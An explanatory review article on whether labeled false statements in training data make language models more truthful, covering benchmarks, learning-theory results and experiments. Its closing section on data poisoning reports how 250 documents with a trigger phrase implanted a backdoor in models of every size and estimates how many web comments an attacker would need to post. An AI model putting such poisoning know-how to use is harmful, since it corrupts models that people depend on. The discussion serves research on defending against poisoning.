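# Does training on labeled falsehoods make language models more truthful?

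## What the question asks and how truthfulness is measured

Language models learn to write by predicting text, most of it written by people and some of it false. A developer who wants a truthful model can filter false statements out of the training data or keep them and mark them as false. A *labeled falsehood* is a false statement kept in the training data with a signal that it is false. Labeled falsehoods might help a model tell true from false, or they might teach it the falsehoods themselves. Whether training on them helps depends on how the model receives the signal and on what the experimenter measures afterwards.

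### One false claim in five forms

One popular misconception is that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, and it repeated a version of this claim. The claim can enter training in at least five forms.

| Form | What the model trains on | Direct effect of the training step |
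|---|---|---|
| Bare | A web page that states the claim as fact | The claim becomes more probable |
| With a warning | The same page under a *disclaimer*, a notice that the content is false | The claim becomes more probable after a disclaimer |
| With a correction | A question about knuckles and a target answer that denies the claim | The denial becomes more probable |
| As the worse of two answers | A *preference pair*: one question, a true answer marked better, the claim marked worse | The true answer gains on the false one |
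| As a penalized sentence | The claim itself, with an *unlikelihood loss*, a training term that lowers the probability of chosen words | The claim becomes less probable |

Developers can also attach a tag rating the source of the text, or an instruction to produce a falsehood. A *negative example* is a training item that shows the model what not to produce or accept.

### What a training step changes

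A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that does come next in the text, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make that token more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the *next-token loss*:

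L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over the whole text. Suppose a model gives "arthritis" a probability of 1 percent after the words "cracking your knuckles causes". If the text continues with "arthritis", that token adds about 4.6 to the loss. At a probability of 50 percent, it would add only 0.7. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to each token in the text, not on whether the text is true.

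A disclaimer affects this calculation only as part of the preceding text. Training raises the probability of "arthritis" after the disclaimer and the words about knuckles. A user who later asks about knuckles will not include a disclaimer, but the same parameters produce the probabilities in both situations, so a change to one can carry over to the other. The formula alone does not determine how much carries over.

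Developers usually train language models in two phases. *Pretraining* applies the next-token loss to an enormous body of general text and gives the model most of its knowledge. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a much smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose, either with the same loss or with a penalty or comparison like those in the table. Developers can use labeled falsehoods in either phase.

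Experimenters test a model on material kept out of training to find out what it has learned beyond the training items. The results are stronger evidence of a general skill when the test material differs more from those items. If a model trains on the knuckle claim marked false and then rejects a paraphrase of it, it may have memorized one verdict. Rejecting an unfamiliar false claim about knees is better evidence, and rejecting one about contract law is better still.

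### Recognition or exposure

Some people expect labels to teach a model to recognize false claims. Such claims clash with other facts in the training data and tend to appear in certain kinds of writing. A model that has to predict the label "false" gets practice in using those cues, which might help it judge claims it has not seen. Some people compare this to vaccination. A practical argument against filtering out falsehoods is that a model with no exposure to a misconception has had no practice in answering people who hold it.

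The opposite expectation is that the model learns the false claim despite the label. Suppose a one-line disclaimer precedes a page of false text linking knuckle cracking to arthritis. The next-token loss still trains the model to reproduce the page, and every sentence of it strengthens the link. When a later question mentions knuckles, the model may then bring up arthritis without the disclaimer.

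Both could be right about the same model, because they predict changes in different things.

### Discernment, truthfulness and belief

*Discernment* is the ability to tell true statements from false ones, whether or not the model acts on it. Researchers test it by asking the model whether a claim is true, or by using a small classifier, called a probe, to label the claim true or false from the model's internal activity.

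*Truthfulness* is the tendency not to assert false things. It concerns what a model writes in answer to ordinary questions, and it can change even when the model's parameters don't. Lin and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 several prompts, including one that encouraged true answers and one that encouraged false ones, and the model's truthfulness varied considerably between them.

Belief in the training falsehoods is narrower than either. A model has it if, after training on the knuckle claim, it treats that claim as true. "Belief" here means a pattern of answers and implies nothing about an inner life. A model could train on ten thousand labeled falsehoods, get better at spotting new ones, and still assert a few hundred of the originals. The training could then look like a success or a failure, depending on whether a study tested only new falsehoods or only the originals.

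### Why a rejection rate needs true claims beside it

The simplest test of discernment is to count how many false claims a model rejects, but that count means very little on its own because a model that answers "false" to everything scores 100 percent. The risk of a model doing this is greatest with training on labeled falsehoods, because a model that sees many items marked false may learn that "false" is usually the answer.

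Suppose an experimenter tests a model on 100 false and 100 true claims before and after such training.

| Model | False claims rejected | True claims accepted | Rejection of false minus rejection of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 95 | 60 − 5 = 55 |
| After training | 95 | 50 | 95 − 50 = 45 |
| Rejects everything | 100 | 0 | 100 − 100 = 0 |

The rejection rate has risen by 35 points, but the model now separates true claims from false ones less well than before, because it also rejects half of the true claims. Overall accuracy can hide the same fault when the test set is unbalanced. With 900 false claims and 100 true ones, a model that rejects everything is right 90 percent of the time.

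A model that becomes more or less likely to say "false" can also appear to have changed in how well it distinguishes true claims from false ones. To separate the two changes, an experimenter can record the probability the model gives to "true" for each claim and calculate how often a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100 percent. If training only lowers the probabilities uniformly across all claims, their ranking doesn't change, so the score stays the same.

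### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is still the best-known test of truthfulness. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracies, and each is meant to elicit an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is highly probable given the training text. A model that says cracking your knuckles causes arthritis has learned a mistake that is in its training data, whereas a model that gets a multiplication wrong has not learned its data well enough.

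That diagnosis led Lin and colleagues to expect larger models to be less truthful, and their 2021 tests found this pattern. The largest model in the open GPT-Neo/J family was 17 percent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same wording pattern but no misconception behind them, which suggests that odd phrasing was not the cause. The best model overall, GPT-3 with a helpful prompt, answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. They concluded that fine-tuning with an objective other than imitating web text was a more promising remedy than scale. Penalties and preference pairs are objectives of that kind.

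One of TruthfulQA's weaknesses is that it counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answers "No comment" to all 817 questions gets a perfect score. For this reason, TruthfulQA also grades informativeness separately. GPT-3 was truthful on 58 percent of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21 percent, compared with 87 percent for the human participant. If a paper reports only truthfulness after some new training, a higher score may just mean that the model has learned to say less.

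The question set includes 437 questions that remained after discarding drafts GPT-3 consistently got right, so it leans toward the faults of one model from 2020. Two outside checkers disagreed with 6 to 7 percent of the reference answers. Some of that was probably the checkers' own error, but small differences between models near the top of the scale are hard to interpret. Sampling error makes this harder, since a score of 58 percent on 817 questions has a margin of about 3.4 points either way.

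For research on labeled falsehoods, the worst of these problems is probably overlap between the training data and the benchmark. TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, and they concern popular misconceptions, which a developer would also collect to build a set of labeled falsehoods. Unless the experimenter removes the overlap, a gain on TruthfulQA may only mean that the training data included the answers.

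The project also includes a small experiment in training on labeled falsehoods, though its purpose was to make grading easier. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller GPT-3 on about 22,000 answers labeled true or false, so that it could stand in for human graders. Its verdicts matched the human ones 90 to 96 percent of the time on answers from models that were not represented in its training data. So a model can learn from labels to sort true answers from false ones. But this judge had trained on reference answers to the same questions, and it never had to answer a question itself. The result is therefore weak evidence that the sorting would work on new topics, and no evidence that such training makes a model's own answers more truthful.

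### Counting wrong guesses apart from abstentions

Newer tests deal with the "No comment" problem by grading silence as its own category. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set 6,000 expert-level factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model works without search or other tools, under an instruction to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Three figures follow:

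- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, which also include those it declined to answer or answered only partially. Correct answers are excluded, so the rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong.

A model that never answers gets a net score of 0. In November 2025, it would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, because only three scored above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39 percent, and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind the benchmark, moved to a harder version in October 2026 by dropping questions that had become too easy. A model that never answers would now rank lower, and the leading models score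 around 50. The table combines results from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis; figures with "about" are calculated from the others using the formulas above.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 58% | about 4–5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
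| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 gives 20 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones per hundred questions. Which of them is more truthful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A model that knows more is also not necessarily better at holding back when it doesn't know the answer. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second in accuracy on this test but had a hallucination rate of 59 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

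A low hallucination rate can mislead as badly as a high rejection rate. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the leaderboard for the older version, was 1 percent, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model could reach that rate by declining nearly every question. A falling rate counts as progress when accuracy holds steady. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on the older version, OpenAI had cut the rate from 92 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. Results from different versions cannot be compared directly, since Argon's rate was 15 percent on the old questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and 4 percent on the new ones.

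AA-Omniscience and TruthfulQA also measure different failures. An expert-level question about a statute mostly tests whether a model knows the answer and whether it guesses when it doesn't. Few people hold misconceptions about such a question. Training on labeled misconceptions could therefore improve a model's TruthfulQA score without changing its AA-Omniscience score.

### Measuring belief in a particular falsehood

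Neither benchmark shows whether a model has absorbed the specific falsehoods in its training data. Researchers study this directly with *synthetic document fine-tuning*. They generate many articles, reports and posts that all treat a chosen false claim as true, and train the model further on them. They then ask the model a range of questions related to the claim. The belief rate is the share of answers that assume the claim is true.

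The range of questions matters because a single answer is weak evidence. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, picked 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 percent. In one example, the model reliably named the right vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but changed its answer after seeing other agents agree on someone else.

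The proposed remedy is to also test related facts, including what the target fact presupposes, what follows from it and what goes with it. The score multiplies the model's accuracy on the target question by the geometric mean of its accuracies on the neighboring questions. A model that is always right on the target, but right 90 percent of the time on two neighbors and 40 percent on two others, scores 1.0 × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4)^(1/4) = 0.6. Facts with high scores held up better under pressure. When other agents pushed a distraction or a wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy dropped 17.6 percent on roughly the top-scoring third of the facts and 28.8 percent on the bottom third. However, a model that switches to a unanimous group's answer may be treating the group's agreement as evidence, so the switch does not prove that its original answer had no firm basis.

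Xu and colleagues worked with true facts, but the same checks can be applied to an implanted falsehood. If a model says that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, researchers can check whether it also tells a pianist to stop cracking their knuckles, or lists the habit among risk factors when nobody has mentioned it.

Isolating the effect of the labels requires three copies of the model: one trained on the false documents without labels, one trained on them with labels, and one not trained on them at all. Suppose their belief rates are 80, 70 and 5 percent, respectively. The labels removed 10 of the 75 points that the unlabeled documents added, or about 13 percent of the effect. Without the copy trained on unlabeled documents, the 70 percent would look like harm from labeled training. The untrained copy is needed to tell how much of that 70 percent was present before training on the documents.

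## What a learner can infer from true statements alone

If a developer could remove every false statement from a model's training text, the model would have no direct evidence of which statements are false. A statement missing from the text might be false, or true but not yet shown. Learning theorists have studied this ambiguity since the 1960s, and their theorems are the best argument in principle for keeping false statements and labeling them.

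### Gold's guessing game

E. Mark Gold set out the standard model in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). Gold studied grammar, so the learner in his model had to learn a language, defined as a set of allowed sentences. The same mathematics applies to the set of all true statements.

A teacher picks one set from a collection that the learner knows. The teacher shows members of the set one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, so long as every member appears eventually. After each one, the learner guesses which set the teacher picked. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on the right set and never changes its guess again, even if it never knows that it has succeeded. A collection is *identifiable in the limit* if a single learner succeeds for every set in it and every order of presentation.

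In Gold's best-known example, a learner must identify a set that is either a finite set of whole numbers or the set of all whole numbers. The teacher shows it members of the set: 1, 2, 3 and so on. After 1,000 numbers, the set might stop there or go on forever. If the learner guesses "all whole numbers" and the set stops at 1,000, no later example will contradict the guess. If the learner always guesses just the numbers it has seen, it will always be wrong when the set is infinite.

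No compromise between these strategies works either, because any learner that succeeds on every finite set must fail on the infinite one. The teacher shows 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1}, which it must eventually do because {1} is a candidate. The teacher then shows 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then 3 until it guesses {1, 2, 3}, and so on. The whole sequence contains every number, so it is a valid presentation of the infinite set, yet the learner keeps returning to finite guesses.

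If the teacher instead goes through all the numbers and labels each one "in" or "outside" the set, the learner can guess "all numbers" until one is labeled "outside". That label proves the set is finite, so the learner then guesses the numbers labeled "in" so far. This guess is correct once every number in the set has appeared. If no number is ever labeled "outside", the original guess was correct.

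Gold proved that labels are enough for every countable collection of sets, meaning one whose sets can be numbered in a list. The learner guesses the first set in the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong set ahead of the right one disagrees with it about some statement. That statement eventually arrives with its label, and the learner discards the wrong set. Once all the wrong sets ahead of the right one are gone, the learner guesses the right set.

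### When true statements are enough

For some collections, the learner doesn't need labels. If Gold's collection contained only the finite sets, guessing the numbers seen so far would work. In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact dividing line. A collection is identifiable from true statements alone if and only if every set L in it has a finite subset T, called a tell-tale, such that

no set L′ in the collection satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

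True statements can show a learner that its guess is too small, but never that it is too large. A tell-tale for a candidate L is a finite subset of L that no smaller candidate fully contains, so a learner that has seen it can guess L without risking a guess that is too large. In Gold's example, the set of all numbers has no tell-tale, because every finite set of numbers is itself a smaller candidate.

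A collection can fail Angluin's condition with far fewer candidates than Gold's has. Suppose that either every number is in the set or exactly one is missing. A learner that has seen every number up to 1,000 except 7 cannot tell whether 7 is missing from the set or just hasn't appeared yet. A model trained on perfectly filtered health advice would be in a similar position if it never saw the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because it could not tell whether the claim was filtered out as false or had just never come up.

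The sets of multiples (all multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on) do meet the condition. The number 6 is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because the other candidates that contain it, the multiples of 1, 2 and 3, are all larger sets. The learner can guess the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. Labels still help. After seeing 6, 12 and 18, the learner might still see 3 and have to change its guess. If it sees 6 labeled "in" and 2 and 3 labeled "outside", only the multiples of 6 remain. Those three labels also determine whether each unseen number is in the set, but only because the learner knew beforehand that the answer was a set of multiples.

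### Detecting falsehoods in a model's output

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to language models. Each candidate set contains the statements that are true in one possible world. A detector receives the true statements of the actual world one at a time, and it can check whether the language model is able to output a particular statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether the model can output anything false.

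They proved that a detector shown only true statements can do this exactly when the collection of possible worlds is identifiable in the limit. The proof has to run in both directions:

- If a learner can identify the actual world, the detector runs that learner and checks longer and longer stretches of the list of all statements. It looks for one that the model can output and that is false in the world the learner has guessed.
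- If a detector works, a learner can use it to identify the actual world. It treats each candidate set as though it were a model's output and runs the detector on it. The detector flags any candidate that is too large, since it contains falsehoods, and the true statements themselves rule out any candidate that lacks one of them. The learner guesses the first candidate that passes both checks.

So checking a model for falsehoods is as hard as working out the whole truth. The sets of multiples meet Angluin's condition, so by the theorem a detector exists for them. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly offer these sets as a case where detection is impossible, but the error doesn't affect the theorem.

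With labeled true and false statements, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. When a statement arrives with the label "false", the detector in the proof checks whether the model can output it, and if so reports a hallucination. Until then, it reports none. Every false statement arrives at some point, so the detector eventually catches any model that can output one.

This detector is a lookup table that uses neither the true statements nor the list of possible worlds. After seeing the knuckle claim labeled false, it would catch a model that repeats that claim, but it would miss a false claim about knees that had not been labeled yet. The result is therefore no evidence that labeled falsehoods teach a detector to recognize new ones. Gold's learner does judge unseen statements, because each candidate world specifies whether every statement is true or false, but its judgments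 are reliable only after the labels have eliminated the wrong worlds listed before the right one. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled falsehoods a reliable detector needs.

### Producing true statements

A truthful model also has to write true statements, which is in one sense easier than detecting false ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* that if the true statements form one set in any countable collection of infinite sets, an algorithm shown only true statements can eventually produce new true statements and nothing else, even when it cannot identify which set they form.

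A model can avoid mistakes without identifying a set if it produces only items that are certain to be in it. Suppose the set contains every even number, and either all the odd numbers or only finitely many of them. No learner can identify the set from members alone, for the same reason as in Gold's example. But a model that produces only even numbers never makes a mistake, though it leaves out any odd numbers that are in the set.

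Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that if the collection is not identifiable, no model that writes one token at a time and is trained on true statements alone can achieve both *consistency* and *breadth*. Consistency means that the model produces nothing false, and breadth means that it can produce every true statement it has not yet seen. The result still holds if the model may omit any finite number of true statements, provided that its range of outputs eventually stops changing.

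Their training examples are random draws, so the difficulty does not depend on a teacher who chooses a misleading order. When the random examples include both true and false statements with correct labels, a learner can identify the right set in every countable collection. Its chance of being wrong after n examples is at most

C × e^(−cn),

where C and c are positive constants that depend on how likely each statement is to come up. The learner can then generate with both consistency and breadth. The exponential makes this sound fast, but the theorem puts no lower limit on c. If C is 10 and c is 0.01, then 1,000 examples bring the bound down to about 0.05 percent. If c is 0.00001, the same bound takes a million examples.

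| Task | With true statements only | With every statement labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the set of true statements | Possible only under Angluin's condition | Always possible |
| Detect whether a model can output a falsehood | Possible only under Angluin's condition | Always possible |
| Produce new true statements and no false ones | Always possible | Always possible |
| Produce all the true statements and no false ones, one token at a time | Possible only under Angluin's condition | Always possible |

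"Always" here means for every countable collection, and the last two rows apply to infinite sets. The third row matters most for truthfulness. In this theory, a model can become perfectly truthful without seeing a labeled falsehood, if it says less. The labels let it say more without error. On TruthfulQA, that would show up in the score for answers that are both truthful and informative.

### Errors from error-free text

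The theorems so far are about what happens eventually. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) instead studied a pretrained model that has seen a finite amount of text, all of it true. They found that it will still produce falsehoods, at a rate related to how well its own probabilities separate true statements from false ones.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| their sizes. Use the model as a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then test this classifier on an even mixture of true statements from the training distribution and randomly chosen falsehoods. It can go wrong in two ways, and both lead to false output:

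- Some falsehoods are above the line. If 10 percent of them are, each has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 10 percent of what the model writes.
- Some true statements are below the line. Suppose they make up 10 percent of the training distribution. A well-calibrated model also places about 10 percent of its output below the line. True statements can account for only a small part of that, at most |V|/|E|, so falsehoods make up nearly all the rest.

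The classifier is wrong on 10 percent of each half of the test, so its error rate is 10 percent. But the two amounts of false output add up to about 20 percent. In general,

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (classification error) − |V|/|E| − δ.

δ is the calibration gap, the difference between the share of the model's output above the line and the share of the training distribution above it. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss.

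Birthdays are a clear example, since no pattern connects a person to a date and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Filtering cannot prevent this, because the text contained no falsehoods. Labeled falsehoods would not help much either, because a label that rules out March 8 for one person leaves 364 other dates and carries no information about anyone else. Labels are more likely to help where falsehoods share a pattern, as spelling mistakes do.

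The inequality sets only a minimum rate of false output, so it does not guarantee that a model which classifies better will write fewer falsehoods. If the classification error is zero, the right-hand side is zero or less, and the inequality allows any rate of false output. The theorem's classifier is the model's own probabilities with a cutoff. A model could learn to answer "true" or "false" correctly when asked while those probabilities stayed much the same.

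The minimum error rate does not apply to a model that gives up calibration. For example, a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after fine-tuning because scoring rules reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a model that is 60 percent sure of an answer scores 0.6 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. With a 9-point penalty for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 3 points on average. The same problem can arise in training if a developer marks both wrong answers and abstentions as failures, because the labels then give the model no reason to abstain.

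### What the labels must get right

A label has to identify which statement is false. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that sees pairs of statements and knows that exactly one in each pair is true, but not which one (*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*). Suppose there are two possible worlds. In one, the true statements are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and in the other they are b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. A single true statement identifies the world. The pairs (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and so on never identify it, however many the learner sees, because they fit both worlds equally well. Li and colleagues proved that when the data contain no errors, a learner can identify strictly fewer collections from such pairs than from true statements alone. An ordinary preference pair avoids this problem because it marks which answer is better.

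The labels also have to be correct. If a single true statement is labeled false and the model can output it, the detector of Karbasi and colleagues will report a hallucination forever, even if the model never outputs anything false. They leave the effect of wrong labels open. Li and colleagues found that a learner can tolerate a fixed number of bad pairs in some collections. But if the number of bad pairs can grow without limit, however slowly, no learner can reliably tell any two candidates apart.

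In real datasets, the number of errors tends to grow with the size of the dataset. This is less of a problem than the theorem suggests, because the theorem lets an adversary choose the errors. When mistakes are random, it is much easier for correct examples to outnumber them. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) surveys work on versions of Gold's game that limit the density of errors.

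### From the theorems to a trained network

Both Karbasi and colleagues and Kalavasis and colleagues present their results as theoretical support for training models on human feedback, which includes negative examples. The support is weaker than it sounds because their learners have unlimited time and computing power, and the positive results also require every statement to arrive eventually with a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues point out that such simplifications strengthen an impossibility result, because a task that is impossible under ideal conditions should be no easier in practice. But the simplifications make the positive results less applicable, since a developer can label perhaps a few million statements and the guarantee depends on labeling every one that could appear.

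The impossibility results are also limited, because they rule out only a learner that succeeds in every case. If a model is trained on a million pages about joints and none of them links knuckle cracking to arthritis, that is some evidence against the link. The theorems leave out this kind of inference because they include cases where a true statement is so rare that its absence is almost no evidence against it. Common misconceptions are rarely like that, because if they were true, many people would have written about the evidence for them.

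Cognitive scientists have had a similar debate about children. As Johnson (2004) recounts, some reasoned that a child who gets no negative evidence must have an innate ability that stops her from learning too large a language, and many saw Gold's theorem as the precise form of this argument. Researchers disagree about what the theorem shows. A restricted set of candidates can partly substitute for negative examples, as the sets of multiples illustrate, and a neural network also favors some patterns over others before it sees any data.

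The largest gap between the theorems and practice is in how the learner uses the label. Every learner in these proofs follows a rule that its designer wrote, such as discarding any candidate that contains a statement labeled false. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss, has no such rule. In Gold's labeled game, a learner that ignored the labels would see every number whichever set the teacher had picked, so its examples would contain no information about the set. It would do worse than a learner that saw only true statements. The theorems cannot determine how close a network comes to ignoring a label, such as a written warning, so that question needs experiments.

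## What models learn from false statements that carry no label

A model might discount some falsehoods without labels, so measuring what labels add requires a baseline trained on the same falsehoods unlabeled. Because mistakes often contradict one another and true statements do not, next-token training could favor the truth even when half of the text is wrong. Labels would then add little.

### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

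In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this by training transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, from scratch on math problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, with neither labeled. In one dataset the errors were random, so a step that should have given 2x + 15 might give 2x + 11. In another they were coherent, meaning that the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

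The usual test compares the probabilities a model assigns to the correct solution and to one wrong solution. This is misleading when errors can take several forms. Suppose half of the training solutions to a kind of problem are correct and the other half are split evenly among five different errors. A model that only reproduces these frequencies assigns 50 percent to the correct solution and 10 percent to each error. Its pairwise accuracy is 100 percent because the correct solution is more probable than any single error, even though the model produces correct solutions no more often than they appear in its data.

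Krestnikov instead adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have produced:

share = p(correct) / (p(correct) + Σ p(wrong))

In the example, the share is 50 / (50 + 5 × 10) = 0.500. A model that matches frequencies gets this score however many forms the errors take, so a higher score means training has made the model give the truth more weight than its frequency alone would.

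With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters had a share of 59.0 percent. Its pairwise accuracy was 87.4 percent, which overstates how far the model was above chance by a factor of about four. The share was almost the same, 59.4 percent, with a second dataset in which each problem appeared with only one solution.

Smaller models showed no preference for the truth on the main dataset. Their shares ranged from 18.6 percent at 3.5 million parameters to 44.1 percent at 26 million. These low figures don't mean that the models preferred errors, because a model that can't do the arithmetic spreads its probability over wrong answers whatever it trained on. In a related test, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on correct solutions scored 64 percent, while a competent model would score close to 100. On the second dataset, the preference was already present at 12 million parameters,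 so the size at which it begins differs between the two datasets.

When the wrong solutions followed one coherent false rule, the correct solution's share was 43.5 to 48.8 percent across the main models. Most of the shortfall from 50 percent arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. The models had learned the false rule about as well as the true one.

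Frequency then determined which of the two the models preferred. The smallest model ranked the false solution higher in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent did. Pairwise accuracy is a fair test here because each problem has only one wrong solution. Random errors also gained from being in the majority, but less than their frequency would suggest. With two random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give correct solutions a share of 33 percent, and the model with 86 million parameters gave them 45 percent. With four errors for every correct solution, the shares were 20 and 36 percent.

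### Errors a model can predict

Krestnikov originally explained the preference for truth as a result of compression. A true rule describes many answers briefly, while a jumble of errors takes more space to describe, so a network trained to predict well might settle on the truth. In the November revision, Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the first version of the paper, dated March 2026: that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, that models rank coherent errors above the truth, and that the preference exists at every model size.

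The claim about complexity rested on pairwise accuracy. In one experiment, the wrong solutions followed several false rules instead of one. As the number of rules increased from two to ten, pairwise accuracy rose from 79 to 90 percent, even though the correct solutions' share of the probability fell from 47.8 to 38.7 percent. Accuracy rose because the added rules divided the wrong solutions' probability among more alternatives, which made each one less likely to beat the correct solution, and not because the model increasingly preferred the truth.

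A later experiment points to predictability instead. Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and varied how the data chose among them. These are the shares for a model of 474 million parameters:

| How the data chose the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a calculation the model never learned | 54.8% |
| By the sum of two digits in the problem | 49.2% |
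| By one digit in the problem | 43.4% |

When the model could predict the error from the problem, the correct answer's score fell from about 5 points above the frequency-matching score to about 7 points below it. The pattern held in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

The drop below 50 is harder to interpret than the rise above it, because it could mean that the model had shifted toward the false system or only that it was less sure of the correct answer. The saved results are not enough to tell which. The correct answer still had 65 percent of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected. One false rule of a different construction was an exception to the finding on coherent rules, leaving the correct answer with 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and train on far more varied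 text.

Scattered errors do less damage to what a model writes than their combined share suggests. A model that always writes its most probable answer will write the true one if it is more probable than any single error, even when the errors together are just as probable. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of problems this way, compared with 35.5 percent for those trained with coherent errors. Because this effect inflates pairwise accuracy, that score is a poor measure of whether training favors truth, but the effect also makes answers more truthful.

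### Misconceptions in real training text

A popular misconception resembles a coherent error because people tend to get the fact wrong in the same way. Nearly everyone who is wrong about knuckle cracking says that it causes arthritis, whereas misremembered dates vary from person to person.

In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) looked for 12 disputed medical claims in public collections of training text. In Dolma, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens, 31 percent (about 46,000) of the documents that took a side on whether vaccines cause autism supported the link. The share was 61 percent for the claim that fluoridated water raises cancer risk and 66 percent for the claim that magnet therapy treats arthritis. They tested three models whose training data is public, and none of them denied the fluoride claim or the magnet claim.

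The models' endorsement of a claim correlated more closely with the share of documents supporting it than with the number. Magnet therapy had about 330 supporting documents in Dolma, less than 1 percent of the number supporting a link between vaccines and autism, but few documents argued against it. This fits Krestnikov's result for coherent errors, where models favored the more common answer. The evidence is weaker than Krestnikov's because it is a correlation across 12 claims, and GPT-4o judged the stance of a sample of at most 100 documents per claim.

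The wording of the question mattered too. General-purpose models supported a claim in 10 percent of their answers when Jia and colleagues asked whether there was any evidence for it, and in 31 percent when they asked how the supposed cause produced its effect. A model can have learned both the claim and its refutation, and the question then affects which one it writes.

### How few documents an attacker needs

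People sometimes deliberately insert falsehoods into training data, a practice known as data poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. A hundred such documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

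An attacker could feasibly plant 250 documents in a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13 percent chance of surviving into a training set. At that rate, the attacker would need to post on about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013), which is possible with automated commenting.

These 250 documents taught the model how to respond to a trigger, not to repeat a false claim. The number of documents mattered for the trigger, but for medical claims their share of the training data mattered more. This is probably because no other document in the training data shows what should follow the trigger, whereas every accurate page on vaccines counters a false claim about them.

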